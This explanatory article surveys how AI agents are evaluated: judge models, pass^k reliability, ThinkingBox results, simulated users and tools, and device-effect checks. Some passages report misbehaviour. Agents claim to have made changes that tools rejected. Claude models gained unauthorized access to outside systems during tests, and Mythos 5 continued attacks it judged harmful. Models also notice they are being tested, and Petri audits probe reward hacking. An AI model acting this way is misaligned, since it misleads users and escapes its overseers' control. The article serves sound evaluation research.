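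Giving the judge a correct answer may not help either. Verma and colleagues compared six judges with a program that scored the choice, arguments, order and coverage of tool calls. On hard requests without a reference answer, the judges' scores were 77% to 82% aligned with the program's for most of the agents tested. Providing the reference improved some judges but lowered average alignment by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues think these two judges penalized harmless differences in order. But the program also penalizes such differences, so the judges may only have penalized them more harshly.

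The program also makes mistakes. In a check of 120 hard cases, a human reviewer agreed with 92.7% of its scores overall but only 82.5% of its scores for arguments, because the program marked down extra arguments that the tool allowed.

Some newer judges gather evidence before they decide. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, compared five of them and found uneven gains. The comparison used tests of which answer people prefer, so it provides little information about how well these judges find evidence in a trace.

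### Should a test judge the path?

Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution, but advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tools for complex ones. Cao and colleagues object that an outcome check gives the same score to an agent that bypasses authorization and one that follows every required step.

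The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Anthropic's own example of a refund test checks that the refund went through, but it also requires the agent to call `verify_identity`, `process_refund` and `send_confirmation`. AgentPex doesn't require one exact sequence of calls for every task. The harder question is which steps the agent must actually take.

A test needs to check that the agent got a guest's consent, because the guest might have said no, but it doesn't need to check that the agent looked up Manila before Naples. Many rules are less clear. One airline agent added $248 and $259 in its reply and correctly got $507, although its instructions required it to use a calculator tool. Sharma and colleagues note that this could count as a fault or as a sensible shortcut, and that instructions rarely separate mandatory rules from advice.

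Outcome checks can also reject valid solutions. Cao and colleagues found tau-bench tasks in which one check accepted an alternative solution but the database check rejected it. *TIER* (2026) reports that training agents with rewards for matching a reference path failed on longer tasks because it penalized valid alternatives, and that rewarding only the outcome also failed because it gave too little feedback.

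A test that uses both kinds of check also needs a way to combine their results. *EnvFactory*, which also trains agents, adds a score for the path to a score for the final state, so a correct final state can partly make up for a bad path. Cao and colleagues multiply their checks, so a single breach reduces the score to zero. That is appropriate when an agent skips authorization but harsh when it slightly misstates a rule. They suggest that future work weight breaches by risk.

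## If an agent succeeds once, will it succeed again?

An agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time because a language model's output is partly random. Two runs that start from the same request and the same records may end with different tool calls. A company that wants an agent to handle thousands of refunds needs to know how often the agent gets the same kind of refund right, and a single successful run can't show that.

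Researchers use three measures, which they average over all the tasks in a test:

- **pass@1** is the share of single attempts that succeed.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

The pass@k measure comes from programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer service, where every attempt affects a real customer.

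To estimate these chances, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 attempts, and k is 2. The five attempts form ten pairs. Both attempts succeed in three of the pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. The agent's pass@1 is 60%.

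A common shortcut for pass^k is the plug-in estimate, (c/n)^k, which gives 36% in this example. It is too high on average because it can count the same successful attempt twice. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a similar shortcut for pass@k, which comes close to the exact formula only when n is large.

### How ThinkingBox repeats a task

Microsoft and its academic partners designed ThinkingBox for repeated trials. Its 507 tasks are spread almost evenly across five fictional organizations: an online retailer, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Li and colleagues based the tasks on confidential business cases but invented all the records. They checked every task by hand but don't claim the tasks are a representative sample of office work.

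As Microsoft explains, ThinkingBox gives every attempt its own session so that each one starts from the same records. A program starts new copies of the tool servers, loads the records, and lets the agent and the simulated user talk. It then collects the changes and shuts the servers down. Several attempts can run at once without affecting one another.

Test software can contaminate the records it checks. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that tau-bench's scoring function loads the correct solution into the database and leaves it there. Tau-bench's own scores aren't affected, because the function records the agent's result first. But Chen's software read the database afterwards, so it often scored the correct solution instead of the agent's work. When Chen replayed the agents' calls on a clean database, the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and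 a different agent ranked first.

ThinkingBox's verdict on an attempt is the product of all the task's checks:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

A trial scores 1 if the agent passes every check and 0 otherwise. In every task, a check compares the final records with a stored correct state, and in 30 tasks a judge model also checks the reply. In the other 477, an agent could do the work correctly, describe it wrongly and still pass. Technical errors count as failures, so one fault in the connection to a model can spoil an otherwise perfect set of 20 trials.

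The verdict can also serve as a training reward. Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks, which raised pass@1 on the 507 test tasks from 51.7% to 60.8%.

### Similar averages, different reliability

Li and colleagues ran 18 models on every task 20 times. These are the results for six of the strongest:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed every time |
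|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 54 | 38 |

Claude Opus 5 passes 66.50% of single trials, but it passes all 20 trials on only 47.53% of tasks. The gap would be far larger if the agent had the same chance on every task. With a 66.5% chance each time, it would pass all 20 trials of a task only about 0.03% of the time (0.665^20), and probably wouldn't do so on any of the 507 tasks. It actually did so on 241. It failed every trial on another 106, which means it passed about 60% of the trials on the remaining 160. Most of its successes therefore come from tasks that it nearly always solves.

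*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that if the chance of success varies, pass^k is at least as high as the average chance raised to the power k. A large gap between the two suggests that the trials are not all alike.

Two agents with similar average scores can differ greatly in consistency. The pass@1 scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart, but GPT-6 Astra gave the same result in all 20 trials on 378 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. A company could let GPT-6 Astra handle the kinds of request it always gets right and send the rest to people. It would be much harder to predict which requests Kimi-K3 will get wrong.

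Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 93.89% is useful mainly as evidence that the tasks are possible. It failed every trial of only 31 tasks, so it must have passed, at least once, 75 or more of the 106 that Claude Opus 5 never passed. A company couldn't assume that retrying would get it to 93.89%, because ThinkingBox restores the records before each attempt and checks the result against a stored answer. In a real service, a refund to the wrong customer would still be there when the agent tried again, and there would be no stored answer to check the new attempt against.

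The published pass^20 figures may mix two formulas. Li and colleagues say they used the plug-in estimate, which gives partial credit. An agent that passes a task 19 times out of 20 gets 36% for that task, whereas the exact formula gives it zero. For GPT-5.4, Microsoft's August account reported a pass^20 of 25.25%, which is the share of tasks passed every time. The latest version of the paper reports 30.62% from the same counts. The figure for Claude Opus 5 also equals the share passed every time, but the plug-in formula could produce that only if the agent had no task with between 15 and 19 successes, which is unlikely. Counting only the tasks passed every time lowers Kimi-K3 to 13.4% and Qwen3.8-27B to 7.5%, which makes them look even less consistent.

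An agent that has passed every trial of a task can still fail the next one. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each trial has a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row.

### How the failed runs went wrong

Li and colleagues used fixed rules to put each failed run into one of four categories. The shares are averages over 14 models:

| Category | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 79.9% | A tool rejects a change to an employee's access, and the agent says it has made the change |
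| Wrong state update | 10.3% | The agent grants a customer a third payment extension, although the policy allows only two |
| Incomplete user resolution | 7.0% | The agent closes a ticket about a delayed parcel and ends with an unfinished sentence |
| No state-changing action | 2.9% | The agent looks up a ticket about a missing package but doesn't put it on hold as the policy requires |

The "tool usage" category covers much more than malformed calls. It includes any run in which a tool returns an error, rejects an action or finds nothing, and the agent doesn't recover. In the access example, an employee with read-only access to an application needed permission to make changes. The agent's call was well formed, but the tool returned a message that he already had access. The agent should have removed the old permission and then granted the new one. Instead, it told him it had updated his access.

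The size of this category also depends on the order of the rules. The program checks for tool usage problems first, so a run with both an unsuccessful lookup and a wrong refund counts only as a tool usage failure. Tool usage accounts for 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's, but those figures don't show that either agent rarely makes wrong updates. Wrong updates also made up a larger share of failures in car insurance (29.9%) than in hotel bookings (3.5%).

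Most failed runs would have looked successful to someone who didn't check the records. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had made at least one write call and finished normally, and in 67% the last tool result also contained no error. Comparing the records showed at least one unwanted extra change in 43% of the failures.

### Consistency beyond pass and fail

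Because pass^k rewards an agent only for succeeding, it combines ability with consistency. Rabanser and colleagues try to separate them. They treat consistency as one part of reliability, alongside robustness to faults and rephrased requests, the ability to predict one's own failures, and the severity of any harm. Their score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Scoring constant failure as perfect consistency may seem odd, but a company can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks. With only five runs, the score is somewhat generous, since an agent whose results were coin tosses would average 0.2.

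Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether an agent uses the same kinds of action each time, in the same order and at a similar cost. They ran 15 models five times on each of 26 airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark. Outcome consistency was low for all the models and had improved little over two years of releases. Agents tended to choose similar actions but vary their order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

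Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out too late for that study. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 gave the same result in all 20 trials on 68% of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 75%, so some of the newest agents may be more consistent, at least on business tasks.

Some inconsistency between runs is harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools called and 0.69 for the arguments. Agents were right 90.2% of the time where their tool sequences were most consistent, and 61.2% where the sequences were less consistent. Differences in arguments had no clear relationship with success, probably because many were just different ways of writing the same value, such as "Alice" and "alice".

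Repeated trials are expensive, and the best way to spend them depends on the measure. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give this formula for the variance of an average score:

variance = (variance between tasks) / n + (variance between runs of a task) / B

Here n is the number of tasks and B is the total number of runs. If B is fixed, adding tasks reduces the variance, but adding repetitions doesn't. A tester who only wants an accurate pass@1 should therefore run as many different tasks as possible, even if that means running each one only once. But the tester can't estimate pass^k from a single run per task.

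### Is it the agent or the simulated user?

When a language model plays the customer, either side can cause the conversation to vary between trials. In ThinkingBox, the customer's opening is fixed but later messages can differ, so Li and colleagues say their results measure how well agents cope with a range of conversations, not with exact repeats of one conversation.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, affects how much the agent and the customer each vary. ThinkingBox set it to 1.0 for most agents and 0.3 for the customer. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) used 0 for the agent and 0.7 for the customer, which it describes as the original tau-bench settings. Two studies could therefore report the same pass^k for different reasons.

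Agents vary between runs even without a simulated customer. Yagubyan's tests had no simulated user, and the tools always gave the same output for the same input. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same set of tasks and found that pass@1 differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Some variation remained even at temperature 0. The audit of ThinkingBox's simulated user also suggests that the customer often had little influence. It covered 1,000 conversations with Claude Opus 5, in which the customer sent only 527 messages after the opening request, so in at least 473 conversations the customer sent only the fixed opening.

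There is less evidence about how much the simulated user adds to the variation between runs. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' security, increased the simulated user's temperature from 0 to 1.0, and the average pass rate rose only from 71.6% to 73.0%. But results on individual tasks could still have become less predictable, and in one domain the pass rate rose by 15 points.

Replacing the model that plays the customer can have a larger effect. With the same GPT-5.5 agent, average scores in *UserProxyBench* (2026) ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated user. The agent's pass rate was 52 percentage points lower when the user strayed from its goal, but only 4 points lower when the user revealed information too early. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found less variation, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points across user models, although two of those models gave scores of 39.2 and 44.5.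 Seshadri and colleagues had found a nine-point gap between simulated users. ThinkingBox uses one user model throughout, so differences between user models can't explain why an agent passes one trial and fails the next.

Bogavelli and colleagues came closer to separating the sources of variation in their tests of voice agents. For scores calculated by a program, differences between repeated trials accounted for 53% to 100% of the variance. The researchers attribute this variance to the agents, but the simulated caller also changed from trial to trial, and the analysis doesn't separate the two effects.

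A tester could remove the customer with the "no-user mode" that Barres and colleagues built into tau2-bench, in which the agent operates all the tools itself. But the tasks are also easier for agents in this mode, so a higher pass^k would not prove that the customer had caused the inconsistency.

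## Can an imitation stand in for the real service?

Running a test 20 times requires 20 identical starting points. Li and colleagues could provide them for ThinkingBox because they had built every service the agent used. A company whose agent charges cards through an outside payment processor can't reset the processor's records, and every charge on the live service moves real money. The company can accept that risk or test the agent on an imitation:

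| Setting | Realism | Repeatability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live service | Complete, at the time of the test | Low, because data and availability change | High if the agent can make write calls |
| A coded replica, a program that behaves like the service | Good for whatever the programmers copied | High, because the tester can reset it | Low |
| Replay of recorded responses | Good for calls that someone has recorded | High | Low, but someone has to call the live service to make the recordings |
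| A language model that invents the responses | Uncertain, because a plausible response may be wrong | Low, unless something keeps the responses consistent | Low |

### Testing on the live service

Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, a guide to software for imitating tools, lists practical problems with live APIs. The APIs go down, and hundreds of test runs can easily exceed their rate limits, which cap how many requests a program can send in a given time. The tests may also expose customers' private data, send real emails or book real flights.

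Live services also drift, so the same call returns something different later. *Firefly* gives weather, search results and share prices as examples. If a test's stored answer is Tuesday's share price, an agent that correctly reports Wednesday's will fail. Some tools return a random result on every call.

A test on live systems can also affect uninvolved people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a cybersecurity test with open internet access, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm but treats it as a serious incident.

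Tests can also reach live systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. An imitation is therefore low-risk only if the tester checks that it is cut off from the outside world.

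### Coded replicas

The airline in tau-bench and the hotel in ThinkingBox are programs with their own databases, as are Agent-Diff's copies of Slack and Google Calendar. Smart-home simulators similarly stand in for real devices. These replicas suit the state checks described earlier because a write call actually changes a record, which the tester can then read.

Programmers who write an imitation may overlook details of the real service, such as its error messages. An agent might correct its call after reading a specific error code but give up after a vague one. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared coded replicas of 14 tools from Lark, an office application, with 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, including 25 failed ones. Before each comparison, the researchers recreated the records that existed at the time, so that a replica wouldn't fail because a user was missing. On two measures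 of text similarity to the real responses, the replicas scored roughly three times as high as a baseline, which tended to return generic errors. But 50 interactions is fewer than four per tool on average, so many differences could have gone unnoticed.

A little evidence suggests that findings from an imitation carry over to a live service. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) studied how trained agents cope with problems such as tool errors and empty results. The researchers replaced a simulated distance calculator with a real driving-distance API from the mapping company Amap, then trained and tested the agents again using its responses. The agents' accuracy followed the same trends as before. However, the researchers replaced only this one tool, and calling it doesn't change anything in the live service.

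### Replaying recorded responses

The simplest form of replay gives each tool a fixed response. According to Strands Agents, this fails for longer tasks, where a response may need to depend on earlier calls. For example, if an agent books a flight and then checks the booking's status, a fixed response can't reflect the new booking.

Firefly has a more flexible method. While exploring live servers to create its tasks, it records every call and response. It then answers an agent's calls from these recordings:

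1. If the tool and arguments exactly match a recorded call, the agent gets the recorded response.
2. If no recorded call is similar, the agent gets an error.
3. Otherwise, a language model compares the call with the most similar recorded ones. If the difference doesn't matter, such as a plural in a search term, it returns the recorded response. If only a minor detail differs, such as the file format, it writes a new response based on the recorded ones. If the agent has asked for something else, it returns an error.

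The researchers counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls by a small model at different stages of training:

| What the agent received | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Recorded response, exact match | 33.1% |
| Recorded response, chosen by the language model | 18.4% |
| New response, written by the language model | 13.8% |
| Error | 34.7% |

About 79% of the responses that weren't errors were exact copies of real ones. But more than a third of calls ended in an error, and some of those calls might have worked on the live service. An agent could therefore fail just because its valid solution used calls that nobody had recorded.

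Firefly argues that this is uncommon. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed substantially from the recorded ones, while in successful runs 75.8% of calls exactly matched the reference solution. Firefly concludes that the errors mostly affect calls that were wrong anyway, but the same pattern would appear if the errors had caused some of the failures. Better evidence for its view is that 13.8% of the calls in successful runs also differed substantially, so a run can still succeed when some of its calls differ from the recorded ones.

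*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) prompts a language model to reuse results from a reference conversation where they apply and otherwise to generate "reasonable results". The agent can then continue after making a call that was never recorded, but it may be relying on false information. *ParaAgent* trains its simulator on 241,949 real requests and responses to make invented responses more accurate. It also saves each new response for reuse.

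Firefly covers only tools that need no login and don't remember earlier calls. This restriction and two other quality filters left 240 of the roughly 900 servers that offered any tools. The restriction excludes most of what a customer-service agent does. For example, a recording of booking QX71 can't include a room preference that the agent has just added. Replay is therefore much better suited to testing read calls than write calls.

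### Letting a language model invent the responses

A language model imitating a service can respond to any call, including one nobody anticipated. In 2023, a research system called ToolEmu used GPT-4 to imitate tools, so that researchers could test agents for risky behaviour without building the real tools. GPT-4 is now old, but newer systems still use the basic method.

The hard part of simulating a service is keeping the responses consistent. If the simulator reports a $40 payment and later reports that the customer has never paid anything, the test no longer has a right answer. Strands Agents' software lets several tools share a history of earlier calls and a description of the service, such as a list of available flights. It also checks that each response has the required format, but a correctly formatted response can still contain the wrong price. Strands Agents recommends adding a few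 live tests for the most important tasks.

Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, describe STATEGEN (unrelated to StateGen), a stricter system that PayPal built to produce training conversations. Each scenario begins with a structured record of the facts, such as account balances and transactions. Every tool call then involves two language models:

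rₜ = tool simulator(tool description, Sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Sₜ = state manager(Sₜ₋₁, aₜ, rₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's call, rₜ the response, and Sₜ₋₁ and Sₜ the recorded state before and after the call. The state may contain only facts that were there at the start or that were created by a call with write permission. Suppose the state contains a $40 payment and no refund. If the agent looks up a refund, the tool simulator should report that there isn't one. If the agent then issues a refund, the state manager should record it, and the next lookup should find it.

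These rules are instructions to language models, which may not follow them. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that the state manager "is still an LLM, not a database" and may make mistakes when a call changes several records or is only partly undone. A tester who compares the final state with a stored answer could therefore fail an agent for the state manager's mistake.

The evidence that STATEGEN prevents invented facts is also weaker than it looks. Across 49,331 conversations, a judge model gave the agent an average of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results. But these scores rate the agent, so they reveal little about the tool simulator. Khedar and colleagues didn't compare the judge's scores with human ratings, and they report no test of the system without the state manager.

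Petri has one model simulate even more of the test. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The tester writes a short description of a situation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that an "auditor" model then writes the tested model's instructions, plays an invented user and makes up the tool results. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests, so Petri doesn't need a database with one correct final state.

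### Can the agent tell that it is in a test?

An imitation may be good enough for the agent to do the task but still give itself away. If the agent then behaves differently, the result won't show how it behaves in normal use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates clues that are part of the scenario, such as unusual authority, from avoidable ones, such as implausible users and inconsistent tool responses. Anthropic tried two ways to reduce the avoidable clues:

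| Change | Median relative drop in awareness of being tested, Claude models |
|---|---|
| People rewrote the scenarios | 21.7% |
| A classifier made the auditor redo implausible actions | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These figures count only cases in which a model stated in its reasoning that it was in a test, so they would leave out any in which a model noticed but didn't say so. The changes also made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models seem to have missed them, which could make those models look safer than they are.

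Another way to measure realism is to show a model a test transcript and a real one and ask which is real. If it can't tell them apart, it should choose the test transcript about half the time. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program gave Petri's auditor instructions, tool definitions and code from real use. In tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score), this raised the rate at which the model chose the test transcript from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, so greater realism doesn't always change the result.

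Realistic user messages seem to help less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes giving the auditor a model trained to write more natural messages. Individual messages became more realistic, but the full transcripts were no harder to identify as audits. The researchers found evidence that the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations made the transcripts recognizable.

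Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* when they recreated UK AISI's July incident with simulated tools. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in the original incident, stating that real people were simulated. In the recreations, it often continued its attack even in situations where it said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person.

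A model that thinks it is being tested may therefore behave better because it believes someone is checking, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said the setting is simulated. All these studies used safety audits or cybersecurity tests, where the situation itself may look suspicious, so they don't show how often an agent would recognize an ordinary refund request as a test.

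### Memphis: a simulation built from a real attempt

Some tasks involve much more than software. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) simulates two workers, the shops they visit and the traffic between the shops. The project began with a real attempt in Cairo in October 2026, in which GPT-6.1 Sol directed two people by chat over five shifts. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as it could. It made two, partly because it bought only one of the five suitable stands in a shop and never got more.

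Ahmed and Khalil used the records of this attempt to build Memphis, which covers the first two shifts. At first they wrote the simulator as ordinary code. In every round of checks, they found another situation the code handled badly, such as a worker who kept searching a district after the agent had told him to stop, and the fixes sometimes broke something else. So they had a language model, also GPT-6.1 Sol, play the workers, shops and city. Code still tracks the time and money.

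The language model gave inconsistent results. In one early trial, the workers couldn't find the delivery address without the internet, and 14 finished lamps never arrived. In another, they found it easily. Ahmed and Khalil therefore fixed the likely facts in advance in a file. It includes the stock and prices that the real workers saw, which stay the same in every trial. For things they didn't see, such as the stock of other shops, a program picks values from plausible ranges. Ahmed and Khalil made five versions of the city this way. The simulator has to follow the file and may not add shops, prices or services.

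The model also made the task too easy. In an early version, an agent taped light strips inside cardboard tubes, and this untested design worked every time. Ahmed and Khalil therefore counted how often things had gone wrong in Cairo and instructed the simulator to match those rates. For example, of the 19 times the real workers first requested an item, 12 had failed because the shop had none, not enough or only an unsuitable type. Code decides when the workers themselves make a mistake and what kind it is, because the model had chosen only minor ones.

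After each trial, a separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, looked for errors by the simulator or the grader that might have changed the number of lamps. In the final ten trials with GPT-6.1 Sol as the agent, Claude found no such error in seven, an error that was unlikely to have mattered in two, and an error that plausibly did in one. Ahmed and Khalil checked four of the project's audits by hand and agreed with three of the verdicts.

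These audits compare a trial with the facts file, so they can't find mistakes in the file itself. Comparing simulated and real rates of setbacks revealed one such mistake. Real technicians had missed 3 of 5 promised times, but the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of theirs. The simulator had followed the file correctly, but the file had made only one technician unreliable. For six of the eight kinds of setback, the 90% intervals for the simulated and real rates overlapped, but some of the real rates came from only a handful of cases.

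Ahmed and Khalil also ran trials with a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them:

| Agent | Average lamps without the hint | Average lamps with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

Runs with the hint show that the task is possible in the simulation. Without the hint, both agents often repeated mistakes from the real attempt, such as buying too few stands or giving up the search too early. That similarity is partly built in, because stands are scarce in the facts file and Ahmed and Khalil knew how the real attempt had failed. They also based the hint on GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes, which may explain why it helped Claude Opus 5.5 less.

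### How far can a simulator's errors move a score?

Ahmed and Khalil give a mathematical limit on the difference between an agent's average score in a simulation and its average score in reality:

|real score − simulated score| ≤ R × (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_H)

R is the maximum score, H is the number of steps, and each E is the expected error at one step. A step's error is the largest difference between any outcome's probability in reality and in the simulation. If a shop is out of stock 60% of the time in reality and 61% in the simulation, and nothing else differs, the error is 1 percentage point.

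The limit follows from comparing two runs of the agent side by side, one with the real service and one with the imitation. The agent behaves the same way in both as long as their histories match. At each step, the chance that the runs first diverge is at most the expected error, so the chance that they ever diverge is at most the sum of those errors. If they do diverge, their scores can differ by at most R.

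Suppose a test has ten steps, an expected error of 1% at each, and a score from 0 to 1. The average score in the simulation can then differ from the real average by at most 1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. An agent that averages 0.7 in the simulation would average between 0.6 and 0.8 with the real service. With 100 such steps, the limit rises to 1, which is useless because two scores can never differ by more than 1.

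A simulation's expected errors depend on which situations a particular agent would reach in reality, so a mistake about a shop that the agent never contacts doesn't count. Ahmed and Khalil's main argument for building a simulation from a model's own attempt is that the recorded facts should cover the situations that model tends to reach. Other agents may reach different ones. Claude Opus 5.5's trials more often involved businesses that the real workers had never dealt with, so its scores probably depend more on invented facts.

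More real attempts would reduce some of the errors, but slowly. With only five observations, the 90% interval for how often technicians miss their promised times runs from 27% to 85%. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that narrowing the interval to within ten percentage points either way would take about 65 observations, or 13 attempts like the one in Cairo. More attempts wouldn't stop the simulator from departing from the facts it already has.

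Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the one-step errors, so their formula puts no actual limit on how wrong a Memphis score could be. They also have only one real attempt for comparison, and it lasted five shifts instead of two. They acknowledge having no evidence that Memphis scores predict how well an agent would manage real workers.

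## What is different about checking effects on devices?

When an agent changes a hotel booking, the database record is the result the tester wants to check. When an agent turns on a heater, the record shows only what the heater reports, but the user wants a warm room. The heater can accept the call and report that it is "on" while the room stays cold for an hour, perhaps because the heating element has failed or someone left a window open. A tester can therefore check three different things:

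| What the test checks | Evidence for the heater | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The command | The agent set a target of 22°C, and the call succeeded | The heater ignored the command |
| The reported state | The heater's status is "on" and its target is 22°C | The heater gives off no heat |
| The physical result | A thermometer in the room reads 22°C an hour later | The sun warmed the room, and the heater did nothing |

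Some tests of smart-home agents check only the state the device reports, even when the user asked for a physical result. *HomeFlow* (June 2026), a paper from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, gives the example of a woman whose study is cold, at about 13°C. The agent passes the temperature check if the air conditioner is on, in heating mode, and set to between 23.5°C and 24.5°C. The check doesn't include the room's temperature.

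A simulator may not separate the command from the reported state. In HomeFlow's published code, the command to set a simulated light's brightness just stores the requested number as the light's brightness, so the light can't accept a valid command and stay dark, as a real one might.

### Simulating a room that warms up slowly

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated home whose rooms respond gradually to the devices in them. The simulator models 17 types of device on Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate and operate. Each device has attributes, such as a fan speed, and most have commands that change them. The simulator also enforces the order of operations, so an agent has to turn on an air conditioner before adjusting its fan.

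Every room has a temperature, a humidity, a brightness and a level of dust in the air. The simulator updates them for every 0.1 seconds of simulated time. Brightness depends only on which lights are on and the natural light, so it responds at once. The other three change in two steps:

y = x + (sum of the effects of the devices in the room)

new x = y + α × 0.1 × (b − y)

Here x is the current value, b is the value the room would settle at without any devices, and α sets how quickly it returns there. For temperature, α is 0.0002. Suppose an unheated room settles at 14°C, and a heat pump with a target of 22°C adds 0.0001°C at each update. After an hour, or 36,000 updates, the room is only at about 16.6°C. It will never get above 19°C, even though the heat pump is on and has the right target.

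Seo and colleagues say that these equations are a simplified model for testing agents, not an accurate simulation of a house. After the devices stop, temperature takes about 58 minutes to move halfway back to its natural level, while dust takes about 7 seconds, which is unrealistic. But the same starting state and actions always produce the same result, so a tester can repeat a run exactly.

The benchmark has 600 test cases, with 50 feasible and 50 infeasible requests of each of six types. For each case, a program sets up a random home and chooses a goal. GPT-5 mini then writes a matching request, and two graduate students corrected any that didn't fit. The way the test decides success depends on the type of request:

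| Feasible request | Example | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| A question | "How humid is the kitchen?" | A judge model reads the answer |
| An implied need | The living room feels sticky | The humidity must have fallen |
| An explicit command | Set the air purifier's fan to 100% | The fan setting must match exactly |
| A schedule (three types) | Turn off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes | The devices must be in the right state at the right time |

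In every type that involves devices, the agent must also make certain lookups, such as listing the devices in the room, so that it can't pass with a lucky guess.

Only requests that imply a need are checked for a physical result, and any change in the right direction passes. The heat pump in the example above would pass, even though 16.6°C is still cold. However, checking the room lets the agent choose any suitable device, whereas HomeFlow's condition can be met only with one particular air conditioner.

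### When to check

Physical changes take time, so a test can fail a correct agent by checking too early. On requests that implied a need, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 62% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The main reason was that GPT-4.1 told lights to change brightness over two or three seconds, and the simulator checked them immediately. When Seo and colleagues allowed a three-second delay, GPT-4.1 also reached 62%. They defend the immediate check because the users hadn't asked for a gradual change, and because a longer wait lets other changes interfere with the reading. But few people would object to a light that fades in over three seconds, and the immediate check accounted for about a third of GPT-4.1's failures on these requests.

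Scheduled actions have the opposite problem, because a tester might have to wait hours to see the result. SimuHome avoids this by speeding up its clock until the scheduled moment and then reading the devices' states. A test may need more than one reading. In one case, a user wants the dryer to start 11 minutes after the dishwasher finishes, so it should start 100 minutes into the test. The simulator checks that the dryer is stopped at minute 99 and running at minute 100, because a single check at minute 100 could pass an agent that had started the dryer far too early.

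Scheduling was the hardest category for the 18 agents in the study. The newest was GPT-5.1, which is now well behind the best models. These are its success rates, with GPT-4.1's for comparison:

| Request | GPT-4.1: feasible | GPT-4.1: infeasible | GPT-5.1: feasible | GPT-5.1: infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 98% | 82% | 100% | 94% |
| Implied need | 44% | 44% | 80% | 50% |
| Explicit command | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% |
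| Schedule for a set time | 50% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
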